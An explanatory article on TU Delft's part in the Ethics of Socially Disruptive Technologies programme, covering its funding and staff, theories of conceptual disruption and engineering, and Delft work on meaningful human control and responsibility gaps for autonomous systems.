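# TU Delft's role in the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies research programme

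## The programme and Delft's place in it

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a Dutch research programme in philosophy and ethics that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. Its members study what happens when a technology such as artificial intelligence (AI), gene editing or climate engineering unsettles the concepts and values people would normally use to judge it. The University of Twente leads the programme. Two of the six researchers who applied for the funding were from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and Delft philosophers have since sat on the programme's boards, supervised its doctoral candidates and edited its introductory book.

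Philip Brey, the Twente philosopher who heads ESDiT, argued that technology changes basic concepts and values, and that philosophers have to update them before using them to study technology. He made this argument in the University of Twente's announcement of the award, *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. Ethicists usually take these concepts for granted when they assess a new technology. For example, when they ask whether a care robot respects a patient's autonomy, they assume that everybody knows roughly what autonomy is.

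### What makes a technology socially disruptive

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the programme's book (Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, 2023), begins with the contraceptive pill. Once women could reliably delay pregnancy, long courses of study became practical, and the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women got access to the pill. People married later, including those who never took it. The chapter calls this kind of change a social disruption, which it defines as a change that prevents important parts of human society from continuing as before and so produces disorder or upheaval. A socially disruptive technology brings about such a change, typically as part of a larger system of institutions and practices.

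The chapter sorts these effects into three domains, though the boundaries between them are blurred. An artificial womb would affect the human domain because it could separate pregnancy from the body. A bank's use of AI to decide who gets a mortgage belongs to the domain of society, where a biased system may hurt already disadvantaged people more than it hurts the average customer. Gene editing and attempts to stabilise the climate fall under nature.

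Business writers use "disruptive technology" more narrowly, following the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who popularised the term in the 1990s. Hopster (2021) explains in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* that Christensen's disruptive products at first seem worse to existing customers than what they already buy. They find buyers at the fringe of the market, then capture a large share while established firms are still focused on their old customers. Small floppy disks followed this path, but according to Christensen, Uber did not, because it offers much the same service as a taxi. Jeroen Hopster, then a researcher at Twente, replied that floppy disks upset an industry without changing how people deal with one another, what work is like or how politics operates. A theory of markets is therefore poorly suited to studying the effects that concern ethicists.

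Hopster replaced it with seven criteria, including the depth of a technology's effects (whether they reach basic values, capacities and concepts), their range across areas of life, the strength of feeling they provoke, the moral problems they raise, and whether people can reverse them. A technology need not meet all seven, but it counts as more disruptive the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Hopster treats depth as a core criterion and reversibility as a subsidiary one.

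Whether a technology is socially disruptive also depends on the setting. Green energy sustains the status quo by letting people keep living energy-intensive lives, but it also disrupts a reliance on non-renewable fuels that dates back to the Industrial Revolution. Wastewater treatment supports much of modern life and disrupts very little of it, so Hopster calls it a socially sustaining technology.

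This notion is rather elastic, since nearly every technology upsets some arrangement for somebody. Two of the criteria, strength of feeling and the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites, also partly reflect how much attention it has already attracted, so a dull technology with deep effects could score low on both. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) has since offered a new definition, intended to help identify technologies that need ethical scrutiny because they disrupt. It emphasises the strain on people's ability to find their bearings among norms and to coordinate action with others. Hopster had earlier left open whether a disruption is good or bad. The newer account treats the disruption itself as a burden, which counts against the technology in a narrow sense even if the eventual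 result is moral progress.

Benedict Lane, a philosopher at Delft, has questioned the idea of disruptive power more radically. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (Lane, 2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it takes to go on applying a rule in the same way. Lane uses it to challenge the assumption that disruptive power is objective, and with it the hope of explaining or predicting disruption. If Lane is right, a list of criteria cannot fully serve Hopster's purpose. The article addresses ESDiT's central notion, but a Delft affiliation alone does not show that ESDiT funded it.

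### The grant, the partners and the research lines

ESDiT's main funding comes from the Gravitation programme, through which the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science finances consortia for ten years of fundamental research. The Dutch Research Council (NWO), which runs the programme, announced awards totalling €113.5 million to six consortia in August 2019. ESDiT received €17.9 million of this. According to the University of Twente, ESDiT was the first philosophy project to win a Gravitation grant.

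The partner institutions also contribute money. AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, a job advertisement from May 2024, puts the combined budget at €27 million, which implies about €9 million in matching funds. Neither Twente's announcement nor TU Delft's *TPM participates in new Gravitation programme* (2019) breaks down the award by university, so the list of applicants is a better guide to Delft's original weight in the programme. Brey of Twente was the main applicant. The five co-applicants were Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven. Delft therefore had as many applicants as Twente, which led the application.

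Accounts of the consortium's membership differ, mostly because some list only the leading universities and others list every participant. The 2019 announcements present ESDiT as a partnership of Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven, with Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and University Medical Center Utrecht participating. The foreword to *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) names five leading universities, adding Wageningen to the original four. This change fits Wageningen's role in the programme. Its philosopher Vincent Blok coordinated the research line on nature, according to Wageningen's *NWO Gravitation program on Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT)*, and the foreword lists him as a member of the management board. Vacancy notices from 2024 to 2026 give a total of seven institutions, the same number as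 in 2019.

Leiden's part looks smaller. Leiden University (2019) named two professors, Thomas Bäck and Catholijn Jonker, as its participants. Yet a separate overview of the university's five new Gravitation projects omits ESDiT and lists research on mental disorders, healthy living, plants and microbes, and the combination of human and artificial intelligence (Leiden University, 2019).

The original plan, described in TU Delft's project description *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, had three lines of research, on how technology disrupts human beings, nature and society, and a fourth that would combine their approaches and methods. The applicants promised general ways to analyse, judge and intervene in disruptive technologies, which they said nobody had developed before, and they hoped to reduce what they saw as the fragmentation of their field. They also wanted philosophers to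 revise concepts such as responsibility and democracy, and to work more closely with engineers.

In May 2024 the four lines were still in place under longer names: "The human condition", "Nature, life and human intervention", "The future of a free and fair society" and a line for synthesis. The structure later changed, and a Delft vacancy from 2025 belongs to a line on conceptual disruption, meaning challenges to what a concept means. By April 2026 there were nine research lines and three "synthesising workshops", according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Postdoc in Ethics of Technology*. One line covers new methods for the ethics of disruptive technologies. Wageningen University & Research's *Postdoc*, also from 2026, mentions three others: Art, Nature and Sustainability, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

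So the programme's leaders reorganised the research lines rather than just renaming them. Most of the new names in these vacancies, with the exception of Nature, describe a kind of work or a partner discipline, while the old names described parts of the world under pressure from technology. The consortium has also grown, from over 100 researchers in the 2024 advertisement to over 130 in 2026.

Work on general methods, one of the programme's founding aims, has gone more slowly than the 2019 plans might suggest. In a 2026 job advertisement, Eindhoven University of Technology wrote that the field had many methods but no systematic understanding of what makes one adequate for socially disruptive technologies. The new researcher, starting in September 2026 with a little over three years of the programme left, is to work out criteria for success and then devise or adapt a method that meets them.

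### Delft's people and posts

Van de Poel, a professor in ethics of technology, studies values in design and how they change over time. Roeser is an ethicist in the same Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. In 2019 the university newspaper Delta described them as two of the six main researchers behind ESDiT and reported their delight at the grant, "the cherry on the cake" after a decade of pioneering work. The four Dutch technical universities already had a joint centre for ethics and technology, and Delft had its own tradition of Design for Values, which turns moral values into requirements from the start of a technology's design.

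Both Delft applicants later helped govern the programme. The foreword to the 2023 book lists Roeser and van de Poel among twelve current and former members of the management board, which decides strategy and consists of nine professors and the programme manager. In 2024 AcademicTransfer also listed Roeser as vice leader, a role that gave her a seat with Brey on the smaller daily board. The daily board outlines policy for the programme manager to carry out.

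Jonker held posts at both Delft and Leiden, but for ESDiT she counts as a Leiden applicant, not a third Delft one. Delft Design for Values (2019), the Delft institute devoted to that tradition, listed van de Poel and Roeser under ESDiT and Jonker under Hybrid Intelligence, a separate Gravitation programme about AI that augments human intellect. Delft took part in three of the six consortia that won grants that year, and its AI researchers' work in Hybrid Intelligence is not part of its contribution to ESDiT.

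Below professor level, ESDiT's presence in Delft consists largely of research posts. One was a four-year doctoral position, advertised in AcademicTransfer's *PhD Conceptual Engineering as Political Struggle*, with a preferred start in September 2025. Van de Poel and his Delft colleague Eugen Popa would supervise it, with support from Hopster, by then at Utrecht. The project is about conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts, and specifically about who has the authority to revise a concept when the people affected by a technology disagree about it. According to the advertisement, the candidate would have case studies from technologies under development at Delft and other Dutch technical universities.

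James Hutton of Delft, in turn, is one of three supervisors for the Eindhoven post on methods. Together with the Dutch Research School of Philosophy, the consortium held its second PhD school in February 2026, a week-long course that 4TU.Ethics listed as *LC6 Conceptual Engineering, Social Disruption, and Technology*. These shared arrangements make it hard to separate Delft's research in ESDiT from that of its partners, especially in the programme's best-known joint product.

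### The 2023 book and Delft's work outside AI

The 2023 introductory book, edited by van de Poel and colleagues, has chapters on social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs, and opens and closes with a general chapter. ESDiT funded it under NWO grant 024.004.031. Three of its eight editors worked at Delft: van de Poel, the climate ethicist Behnam Taebi and the political philosopher Elena Ziliotti. They led or jointly led half of the six chapters, according to the book's contents page.

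| Chapter | Lead author or authors | Other Delft contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Ibo van de Poel (Delft) | Elena Ziliotti, Stefan Buijsman |
| Social media and democracy | Elena Ziliotti (Delft) | none |
| Social robots | Sven Nyholm (Munich) | none |
| Climate engineering | Behnam Taebi (Delft), Dominic Lenzi (Twente) | Ben Hofbauer |
| Artificial wombs | Lily Frank (Eindhoven), Julia Hermann (Twente) | Llona Kavege (Delft and Twente) |
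| Conceptual disruption | Jeroen Hopster (Utrecht) | Michael Klenk, Samuela Marchiori |

Eight of the 32 contributors had a Delft affiliation, counting Kavege, a Fulbright fellow whom Delft shared with Twente. So did three of the eight lead authors. That is a large share for one of seven institutions, but the ideas are not Delft's alone. The authors worked with agreed definitions of the main terms. According to a note to the introduction, van de Poel coordinated and edited that chapter, while Hopster wrote the first version of the section that defines social disruption, so Delft's contribution to that definition was mainly editorial. The chapter on social robots, one of the subjects closest to AI, has no Delft author.

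Climate engineering is the clearest example of Delft research in the programme that has little to do with AI. It means deliberately intervening in the Earth's climate system to counter some of the effects of climate change, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight away from the planet. The introduction, in a section that Buijsman first drafted, treats these proposals as a challenge to the concept of nature. If people can change the composition of the atmosphere and reduce the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it becomes hard to say where the natural ends and the artificial begins. Van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that the twentieth century saw "the end of nature" may oversimplify nature and contrast it too sharply with artifice, but they still think people's relationship to their surroundings is changing fundamentally. This matters in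 practice because someone who no longer regards the climate as given may also see less reason to let extinctions and rising temperatures take their course.

Taebi and Lenzi's chapter, *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice*, adds the question of what one generation owes the next. Taebi had a background in energy ethics, with earlier books on nuclear energy and engineering ethics. Hofbauer, a doctoral candidate at Delft when the book appeared, worked on the ethics of both researching and using solar climate engineering. The distinction matters because the technology may never be deployed, but the decision to study it comes first and raises its own moral questions.

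Caroline Bollen, another former Delft doctoral candidate, has a background in medical biology and neuroscience. She wrote on empathy and later moved to a postdoctoral post in Eindhoven. She and Hofbauer have both been guests on the programme's podcast, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, where Hofbauer discussed his dissertation with Hopster. Their appearances connect them to ESDiT but don't show who funded their doctoral research. The ESDiT grant certainly covers the book chapter on climate engineering. It may also cover Taebi's and Hofbauer's separate publications on the subject, but confirming that would require checking each one's funding statement.

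## How technologies disrupt concepts and how concepts can be revised

ESDiT's main theoretical idea is conceptual disruption, a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise the concept. The process usually starts when a technology produces a case that nobody has had to classify before. People disagree about which concept applies, or don't know, and they need an answer because something practical depends on it. They can keep the old concept, make it more precise, change it, or introduce a new one. Van de Poel and colleagues point out that disruption need not lead to revision, since people may have good reasons to keep a concept as it is.

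The usual example of a technology disrupting a concept is the mechanical ventilator, which came into use around the middle of the twentieth century. Before then, patients who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat too, so doctors rarely had to ask which of the two signs mattered. The ventilator separated the two signs by keeping the heart beating for some time in patients with no brain activity and no prospect of waking. A medical committee considered several ways of describing such patients, including a new definition of death, and proposed the concept of "brain death".

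Whether these patients counted as dead mattered in practice because they were also the best candidates for organ donation. Organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops, and a surgeon who removes the heart of a living patient kills them. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes the result as normative disorientation. Doctors had relied on the concepts "dead" and "alive" to know what they owed a patient, and for these patients they no longer could.

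### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) divides conceptual disruptions into three types, and the programme's book adopted this scheme. The ESDiT grant also funded the article.

A conceptual gap arises when no existing concept fits. For example, people may be upset when someone kicks a humanoid robot, much as they would be if someone kicked a person. They may also want manufacturers to design humanlike machines responsibly, so that a voice assistant with a female voice doesn't respond patiently and politely to insults. But treating a person as something to design seems improper. Van de Poel and colleagues conclude that people arguably lack a concept for things that call for both responses.

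A conceptual overlap occurs when conflicting concepts apply to the same thing. For example, a genetically modified tomato is both natural and artificial. The choice of word matters because people tend to think of natural things as healthy but wild, and of artificial things as less healthy but safer and under human control.

The third type is conceptual misalignment, in which a concept fits but its use clashes with people's values. Because the concept is easy to apply, people notice the problem only when they reflect on the consequences. One of the book's examples is responsibility for the actions of autonomous weapons, a subject Delft philosophers have worked on extensively.

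These boundaries are not firm. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, accept that what one person sees as a gap, another may see as an overlap. They also warn against assuming that everyone agreed on a concept before the technology arrived, since philosophers were arguing about human nature long before robots existed. Some concepts change without disruption, which the chapter calls silent conceptual change. People now speak of "digital well-being" and "genetic privacy", for example, which may have stretched the older concepts without causing much confusion.

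### Marchiori and Scharp's revision

The most detailed revision of the scheme came from within the programme. Samuela Marchiori, a doctoral candidate at Delft, and Kevin Scharp, a philosopher at the University of Illinois and Twente, had both contributed to the book's chapter on conceptual disruption. They then proposed a different account in *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024), also funded by ESDiT. Marchiori led the work on the classification, and Scharp led the work on the theory of concepts behind it.

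According to that theory, concepts have constitutive principles, which are assumptions that users of a concept take for granted and expect others to share. One example is "Dogs are animals". If someone sincerely denies this, that is some reason to suspect they mean something else by "dog", though they may just have strange beliefs about dogs. Constitutive principles can be false. The everyday concept of time includes the assumption that two events are simultaneous for every observer or for none. Physicists know this is wrong, but the concept still works well enough for everyday purposes such as catching a train.

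This allows Marchiori and Scharp to distinguish disruption from change. A disruption interrupts the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. Conceptual change happens only when people add or drop a concept, or alter the constitutive principles of an existing one. Disruption often leads to change, but it doesn't have to.

Marchiori and Scharp keep the term "gap" for cases where people need to classify something at a certain level of precision and have no concept that does so. They replace "overlap" with "conflict" because many overlaps are harmless. A brown dog, for example, falls under both "brown" and "dog". A conflict occurs when a known fact is inconsistent with a concept's constitutive principles. Van de Poel and colleagues had already said that only conflicting overlaps cause trouble, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about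 terminology. But Marchiori and Scharp also allow for a conflict within a single concept, which extends the theory.

A more substantial disagreement concerns uncertainty. For the purposes of a 2022 article, Guido Löhr defined conceptual disruption as a challenge that leaves people unsure how to classify something. Marchiori and Scharp reply that disruption can occur without such uncertainty. When astronomers in the early 1990s discussed planet-like objects orbiting other stars, they all agreed that these were not planets, because planets by definition orbited the sun. They needed the new concept "exoplanet" but weren't confused about the old one. The same case counts against the book's definition, since nobody had challenged the meaning of "planet".

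Uncertainty can also occur without disruption. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and for a while they didn't know how to explain the result. The cause turned out to be a badly attached fibre-optic cable, and their uncertainty never disrupted the concept of faster-than-light motion.

The new account is most useful for the case of the ventilator. Hopster had described this case as an overlap between life and death, while Löhr had called it a gap because it led to a new concept. Marchiori and Scharp argue that it was an overlap and a gap at different times.

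| Stage | How doctors recognised death | Patient on a ventilator with a heartbeat but no brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ventilator | No unaided breathing, no heartbeat | No such patients |
| Conflict | The same signs, which now disagree | Apparently both dead and alive |
| Gap | No brain activity | Dead, but with no term for this condition |
| New concept | No brain activity | Brain dead |

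Redefining death in terms of the brain removed the contradiction but left doctors without a way to distinguish these patients from other dead people. The first repair therefore created the need for the second, a connection that a scheme with a single label for each case leaves out.

The paper openly simplifies the history, which also involved resuscitation, organ transplants and the electroencephalogram. In van de Poel and colleagues' version, the committee considered a new definition of death and proposed brain death after weighing the options. That sounds more like choosing between two repairs than making one after the other. The table may therefore be better as an analysis of the problem than as a record of what the doctors did.

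Marchiori and Scharp also rank disruptions by severity, meaning how urgently people need to change their concepts. The rank depends on the type of disruption and on the level at which it strikes:

- **Mild:** a gap in the conceptual scheme as a whole. Biologists who discover a new species know that they have no concept for it and can add one.
- **Moderate:** a gap in a single concept or a cluster, where people can make do for a while. Before "privacy" became a concept of its own in the late nineteenth century, they could approximate it with autonomy, dignity, confidentiality and so on.
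- **Severe:** a conflict in a single concept or a cluster. "Alive" and "dead" contradict each other, so doctors couldn't combine them as a stopgap.

A disruption can also spread. If robots make people rethink what a person is, they may have to rethink agency next, and then responsibility.

The severity ranking is the least convincing part of the account. It gives the conflict over the word "planet", discussed below, the same rank as the one over death, although only the conflict over death affected how patients were treated. The demand for organs may explain the urgency of the ventilator case better than the logical relation between "alive" and "dead". Marchiori and Scharp do say that the ranks are only indicative and that disruptions of more fundamental concepts may be more severe.

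They left misalignment for future work, suggesting only that it might be a conflict between a concept's principles and people's values. Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) kept that suggestion in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*. All three original types therefore remain in some form, and the two accounts differ mainly in how they define and group the types.

### Conceptual engineering and the redefinition of "planet"

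Conceptual engineers ask what people ought to mean by a concept, while philosophers who analyse a concept try to work out what people already mean by it. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster et al., 2024), an editorial funded by the ESDiT grant, defines conceptual engineering as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. Hopster and colleagues divide the process into three stages, using the redefinition of "planet" as their example.

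The disruption of the concept of a planet began in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when astronomers with better instruments found many objects similar to Pluto in the Kuiper belt, a region beyond Neptune, and expected to find hundreds or even thousands more. By the existing definition these objects were planets, which challenged everyone's assumption that there were only a few.

The next step is to decide what to do. In 2006, astronomers at the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted to add a requirement that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit of debris, rather than accept that the solar system has hundreds of planets. Pluto did not meet this requirement, and the astronomers also introduced the term "dwarf planet" for Pluto and similar objects. This case, too, went from a conflict to a gap and then to a new concept.

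The last stage is uptake, or getting people to use the revised concept. Astronomers can vote on their own terminology, but they can't make anyone else adopt it, and their decision about Pluto caused an uproar.

Marchiori and Scharp infer from the two cases that people tend to deal with a conflict by revising or abandoning a concept, and with a gap by introducing a new one. They don't claim that this always holds, and two examples with known outcomes would be too few to show that it does.

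Philosophers use different criteria to judge whether one revision of a concept is better than another. Sally Haslanger, for example, has argued for replacing "mother" and "father" with "parent" to promote gender equality. Many conceptual engineers ask whether a concept fulfils its function. In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) argues that they should also consider what else a concept enables people to do or think, including things nobody intended. For example, "fake news" and "disinformation" both refer to the spread of false information, but "fake news" lends itself to discrediting opponents, while "disinformation" lends itself to assigning blame and writing regulations. If two concepts fulfil their function equally well, such differences could be a reason to choose one over the other.

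The article does not yet offer practical guidelines. Those would be harder to produce, because people can use a concept in countless ways and somebody has to decide which uses count. According to 4TU's *Samuela Marchiori*, Marchiori's doctoral project is about methods for revising normative concepts in response to socially disruptive technologies. TU Delft's *S. (Samuela) Marchiori* lists her as an ESDiT research fellow, so the programme probably supported the article.

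Marchiori's ESDiT-funded work with Joseph Sta. Maria, also of Delft, focuses on preventing the disruption of concepts rather than repairing them. It builds on Björn Lundgren's proposal that philosophers could design stable concepts by making them abstract enough. He defined information security as "appropriate access", which depends on what the people involved need and so should survive changes in technology.

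Marchiori and Sta. Maria reply that a concept can also last by adapting. They call a concept's ability to last "conceptual resilience" and treat it as a matter of degree. Their example is goodness, for which Plato sought a single unchanging definition that would cover every case, while Confucius gave different disciples different answers. He told a talkative disciple that a good person is hesitant to speak, and another that goodness means caring for others. With either approach, the concept can keep guiding people in new situations.

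The article takes no position on whether resilience is desirable. Lundgren's example suggests one reason for caution, which is that a concept can avoid disruption by leaving the difficult question open. People who disagree about security can all accept "appropriate access" and then have the same argument about what is appropriate.

### Changing the subject, or only the interpretation

An older objection to conceptual engineering comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Rudolf Carnap had recommended replacing vague terms with exact, scientifically useful ones. Strawson replied that this changes the subject and leaves the original philosophical problem unsolved.

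Hopster and colleagues accept the description but deny that it is a problem. They say the IAU did change what the word "planet" refers to, and astronomy is better off discussing the new subject. This is a good reply for planets, because the old category had little to recommend it beyond familiarity. It is less satisfying for death. Relatives who ask whether a patient has died want an answer to that question, and hearing that doctors now find a different question more useful won't help them. Defending brain death requires arguing that the new definition preserves what mattered about the old one, which is partly a moral argument.

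Löhr raised a different doubt in the title of a 2023 article, *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* A conception is a particular interpretation of a concept. Philosophers can share the concept of justice, for instance, but defend rival conceptions of what it requires. If technologies change only our conceptions, ESDiT's claims that they disrupt concepts are too strong.

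Hopster and colleagues concede that some of the book's cases are of this kind, but they think others call for new concepts. For example, if doctors removed a baby from an artificial womb, "giving birth" wouldn't be quite the right term, because birth involves two living beings and here there would be only one.

On Marchiori and Scharp's theory, a concept has changed if its constitutive principles have. But people would first have to agree on which principles are constitutive, and the test for that gives only a defeasible reason to think that two speakers mean different things. Even closely related work from the programme differs on what counts as a new concept. Marchiori and Scharp treat "information privacy" as a separate concept that filled a gap. The book's chapter, to which both contributed, treats "genetic privacy" as an existing concept in a new setting, with no obvious gap. It would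 be hard to say how the two cases differ. Whether a concept is new or only reinterpreted may not matter much in practice, since a new interpretation of death can change how doctors treat a patient just as a new concept can.

### Western assumptions and thin evidence

In a review of the 2023 book for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, Ratan Sarkar (2025) praised its classification of disruptions but called the book Eurocentric. Most contributors worked at Dutch universities, and Sarkar found that the references to Ubuntu, Māori and Buddhist thought read more like supplements than part of the method.

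Van de Poel and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that they did not believe the book was immune to Eurocentrism. Hopster and colleagues also treat disruption as relative to a conceptual framework. A lifelike robot may unsettle people who distinguish sharply between living and lifeless things, but not a community that already attributes agency to objects. Legal rights for a river disrupt Western ideas of a legal person more than Māori ones. Contact between traditions can also be disruptive. Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises relationships between people, includes ancestors and future generations in the moral community, so its adherents may be puzzled by Western debates about whether the unborn have rights.

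This answers the charge that the theory treats Western concepts as universal, but not Sarkar's complaint that non-Western ideas mostly serve as illustrations. Marchiori and Sta. Maria's article gives non-Western ideas a larger role, because its account of adaptable concepts relies on a Confucian example as much as its account of fixed ones relies on Plato. But that example is a single concept, and the theory of resilience itself draws mainly on ecology, psychology and engineering.

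Sarkar's other criticism is that the book lacks a strong method for studying conceptual disruption empirically, perhaps with social scientists. This is a serious weakness, because philosophers chose the ventilator and Pluto already knowing that concepts had changed. Such cases show that disruption happens, but not how often technologies cause it. Hopster and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the use of words across large collections of text. That could at least reveal when people started to talk differently, though a change in vocabulary is not always a change in concepts. Researchers would also need to decide where one community's conceptual framework ends and another's begins, which the chapter leaves open.

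### Who may revise a concept

Astronomers decided what a planet is, and a medical committee proposed the concept of brain death. Few people would object to astronomers defining their own terms, but everyone has an interest in the definition of death. Hopster and colleagues ask whether experts should make such decisions alone, which they treat as a question of procedural justice but do not answer.

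The Delft doctoral project under van de Poel and Popa addresses this question. According to its advertisement on AcademicTransfer, concepts get their authority only from the people who establish them, and there is a risk of conceptual appropriation, in which interested parties place an ambiguous phenomenon under a concept that suits them. For example, a company might decide for itself what counts as "trustworthy" technology.

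The candidate was to examine whether pluralism in political philosophy can help. Liberal pluralists look for fair terms on which people with different values can live together, while agonistic pluralists regard conflict as a permanent part of politics. The project would also study how to choose between concepts when the values behind them have no common measure. A vote like the IAU's may not settle such cases, because the people affected may disagree about who should get to vote as well as about the definition.

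## Delft's work on AI: responsibility, agency, democracy and manipulation

Delft philosophers have proposed revising the everyday concept of control. When a machine chooses its own actions, the people around it may have too little control, in the usual sense, to be held responsible for what it does. The Delft account of "meaningful human control" is older than ESDiT, but the programme's members now use it as an example of how philosophers can respond when technology disrupts a concept.

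### Responsibility for autonomous machines

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. Autonomous machines can make that control hard to establish. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of a military drone that decides for itself what to attack and when. If it mistakes a civilian target for a military one, neither the officers who ordered the attack nor the designers chose that target. The drone did, but it is not aware of its actions and cannot reflect on them, so it makes little sense to blame it. A case like this, in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody seems properly responsible, is called a responsibility gap.

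Campaigners against autonomous weapons had proposed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required of engineers or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who both worked at Delft, tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). ESDiT draws on the article but did not fund it, because it appeared eighteen months before the programme won its grant.

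They argue that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but decides nothing. Other operators can influence the machine but lack the information or training to do it well.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw their answer from the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process behind the action respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this requirement if they see a person in the street who needs help and know they should go out, but can't. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose that method. Santoni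 de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous machines as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements accordingly.

The first becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of situations, including ones it has not yet encountered. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. One image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

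The second becomes the tracing condition. At least one person who helps design or use the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when the accident happens, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

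The drone probably fails the tracking condition. Its commander had reason to attack military targets and spare civilians, and the drone did not respond to the difference. A single mistake doesn't prove this, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reasonable reliability. The drone fails if it could not generally tell military targets from civilians in the circumstances where the commander used it.

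Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. The programmers may have known the drone's limits but assumed the commander would allow for them. The commander may have accepted responsibility for the attack but overestimated the drone for lack of training. Together they had the understanding the condition requires, but no single person had both parts, so there is still a responsibility gap. If the commander had known the limits and launched the drone anyway, there would be no gap, because the commander would clearly be to blame.

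Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing military procedures are enough to keep robotic weapons under meaningful human control. Making a commander formally responsible for a weapon doesn't ensure that the commander can judge its accuracy, the risk that an enemy will hack it, and whether staff could switch it off in time. But they also reject the view that a human must approve every attack shortly before it happens. In their judgement, the robotic weapons of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised on a disorderly battlefield, though future weapons might be.

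The account also applies outside war, and engineers can sometimes meet its conditions by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city could give such cars separate lanes. Drivers of partly automated cars might need new training and licences so that they know what the car requires them to do.

The account's main weakness is that it leaves unclear which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's aims. Yet they define tracking as a response to relevant *moral* reasons, and the military advantage of an unlawful attack is hardly a moral reason. The attack passes the test if the relevant reasons are the ones people actually have, but fails if they are the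 ones people ought to have. An engineer would need to know which kind is meant before turning the condition into a design requirement.

### Revising "control" or accepting the gap

In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp, Marianna Capasso, Jonne Maas and Lavinia Marin read the 2018 account as a case of conceptual engineering, though its authors had not called it that. Capasso was in Pisa and the other three were at Delft. The ESDiT grant funded the article, and European Union grants also supported Maas and Marin.

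Veluwenkamp and colleagues criticise the traditional engineering assumption that a person controls a system if they can physically intervene in it. They think it leads to the wrong conclusions about cars. It implies that any driver using adaptive cruise control has control, however little they understand the system. It also implies that nobody controls a fully autonomous car, which some people take as a reason to ban such cars.

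Meaningful human control avoids both conclusions, because being able to intervene is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. People in mining and demolition speak of "controlled explosions", even though nobody can intervene once the explosion has started. The crew has control because it arranged the result beforehand.

Critics say this changes the subject, much as Strawson said of Carnap. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that people in this debate should care about the kind of control that bears on responsibility, and that meaningful human control best captures that kind of control for autonomous systems. They don't recommend the concept everywhere, since it would be little use for deciding, for instance, whether someone controls the movements of their own body.

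The reply is reasonable, since the debate was about responsibility from the start. But if philosophers choose a definition of control because it leaves somebody responsible, they can't then use that control as independent evidence that the person deserves blame. They need a separate argument that blaming the commander is fair. Fischer and Ravizza's theory offers one, but it was about individual people, and critics are likely to question extending it to a drone, its programmers and its commander.

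People could also keep the ordinary concept of control and change their values instead. Van de Poel and colleagues classify the drone as a case of conceptual misalignment, because the usual link between control and responsibility clashes with the conviction that responsibility gaps are bad. They mention the philosopher John Danaher as someone who would give up the view that such gaps are always bad. Giving up that view is easiest to accept when every option is terrible and people might prefer that nobody be blamed.

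A responsibility gap is harder to accept for the drone, which can kill civilians by mistake. Veluwenkamp and colleagues point out that if everyone involved expects to have an excuse, nobody has an incentive to prevent the harm. They conclude that designers, engineers and regulators have a duty to prevent gaps they can foresee, or to limit their effects. Some gaps may still be tolerable, but only if removing the threat of blame doesn't make people careless.

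Veluwenkamp has since continued this work at the University of Groningen, with publications that include *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*.

### Voice assistants, agency and personhood

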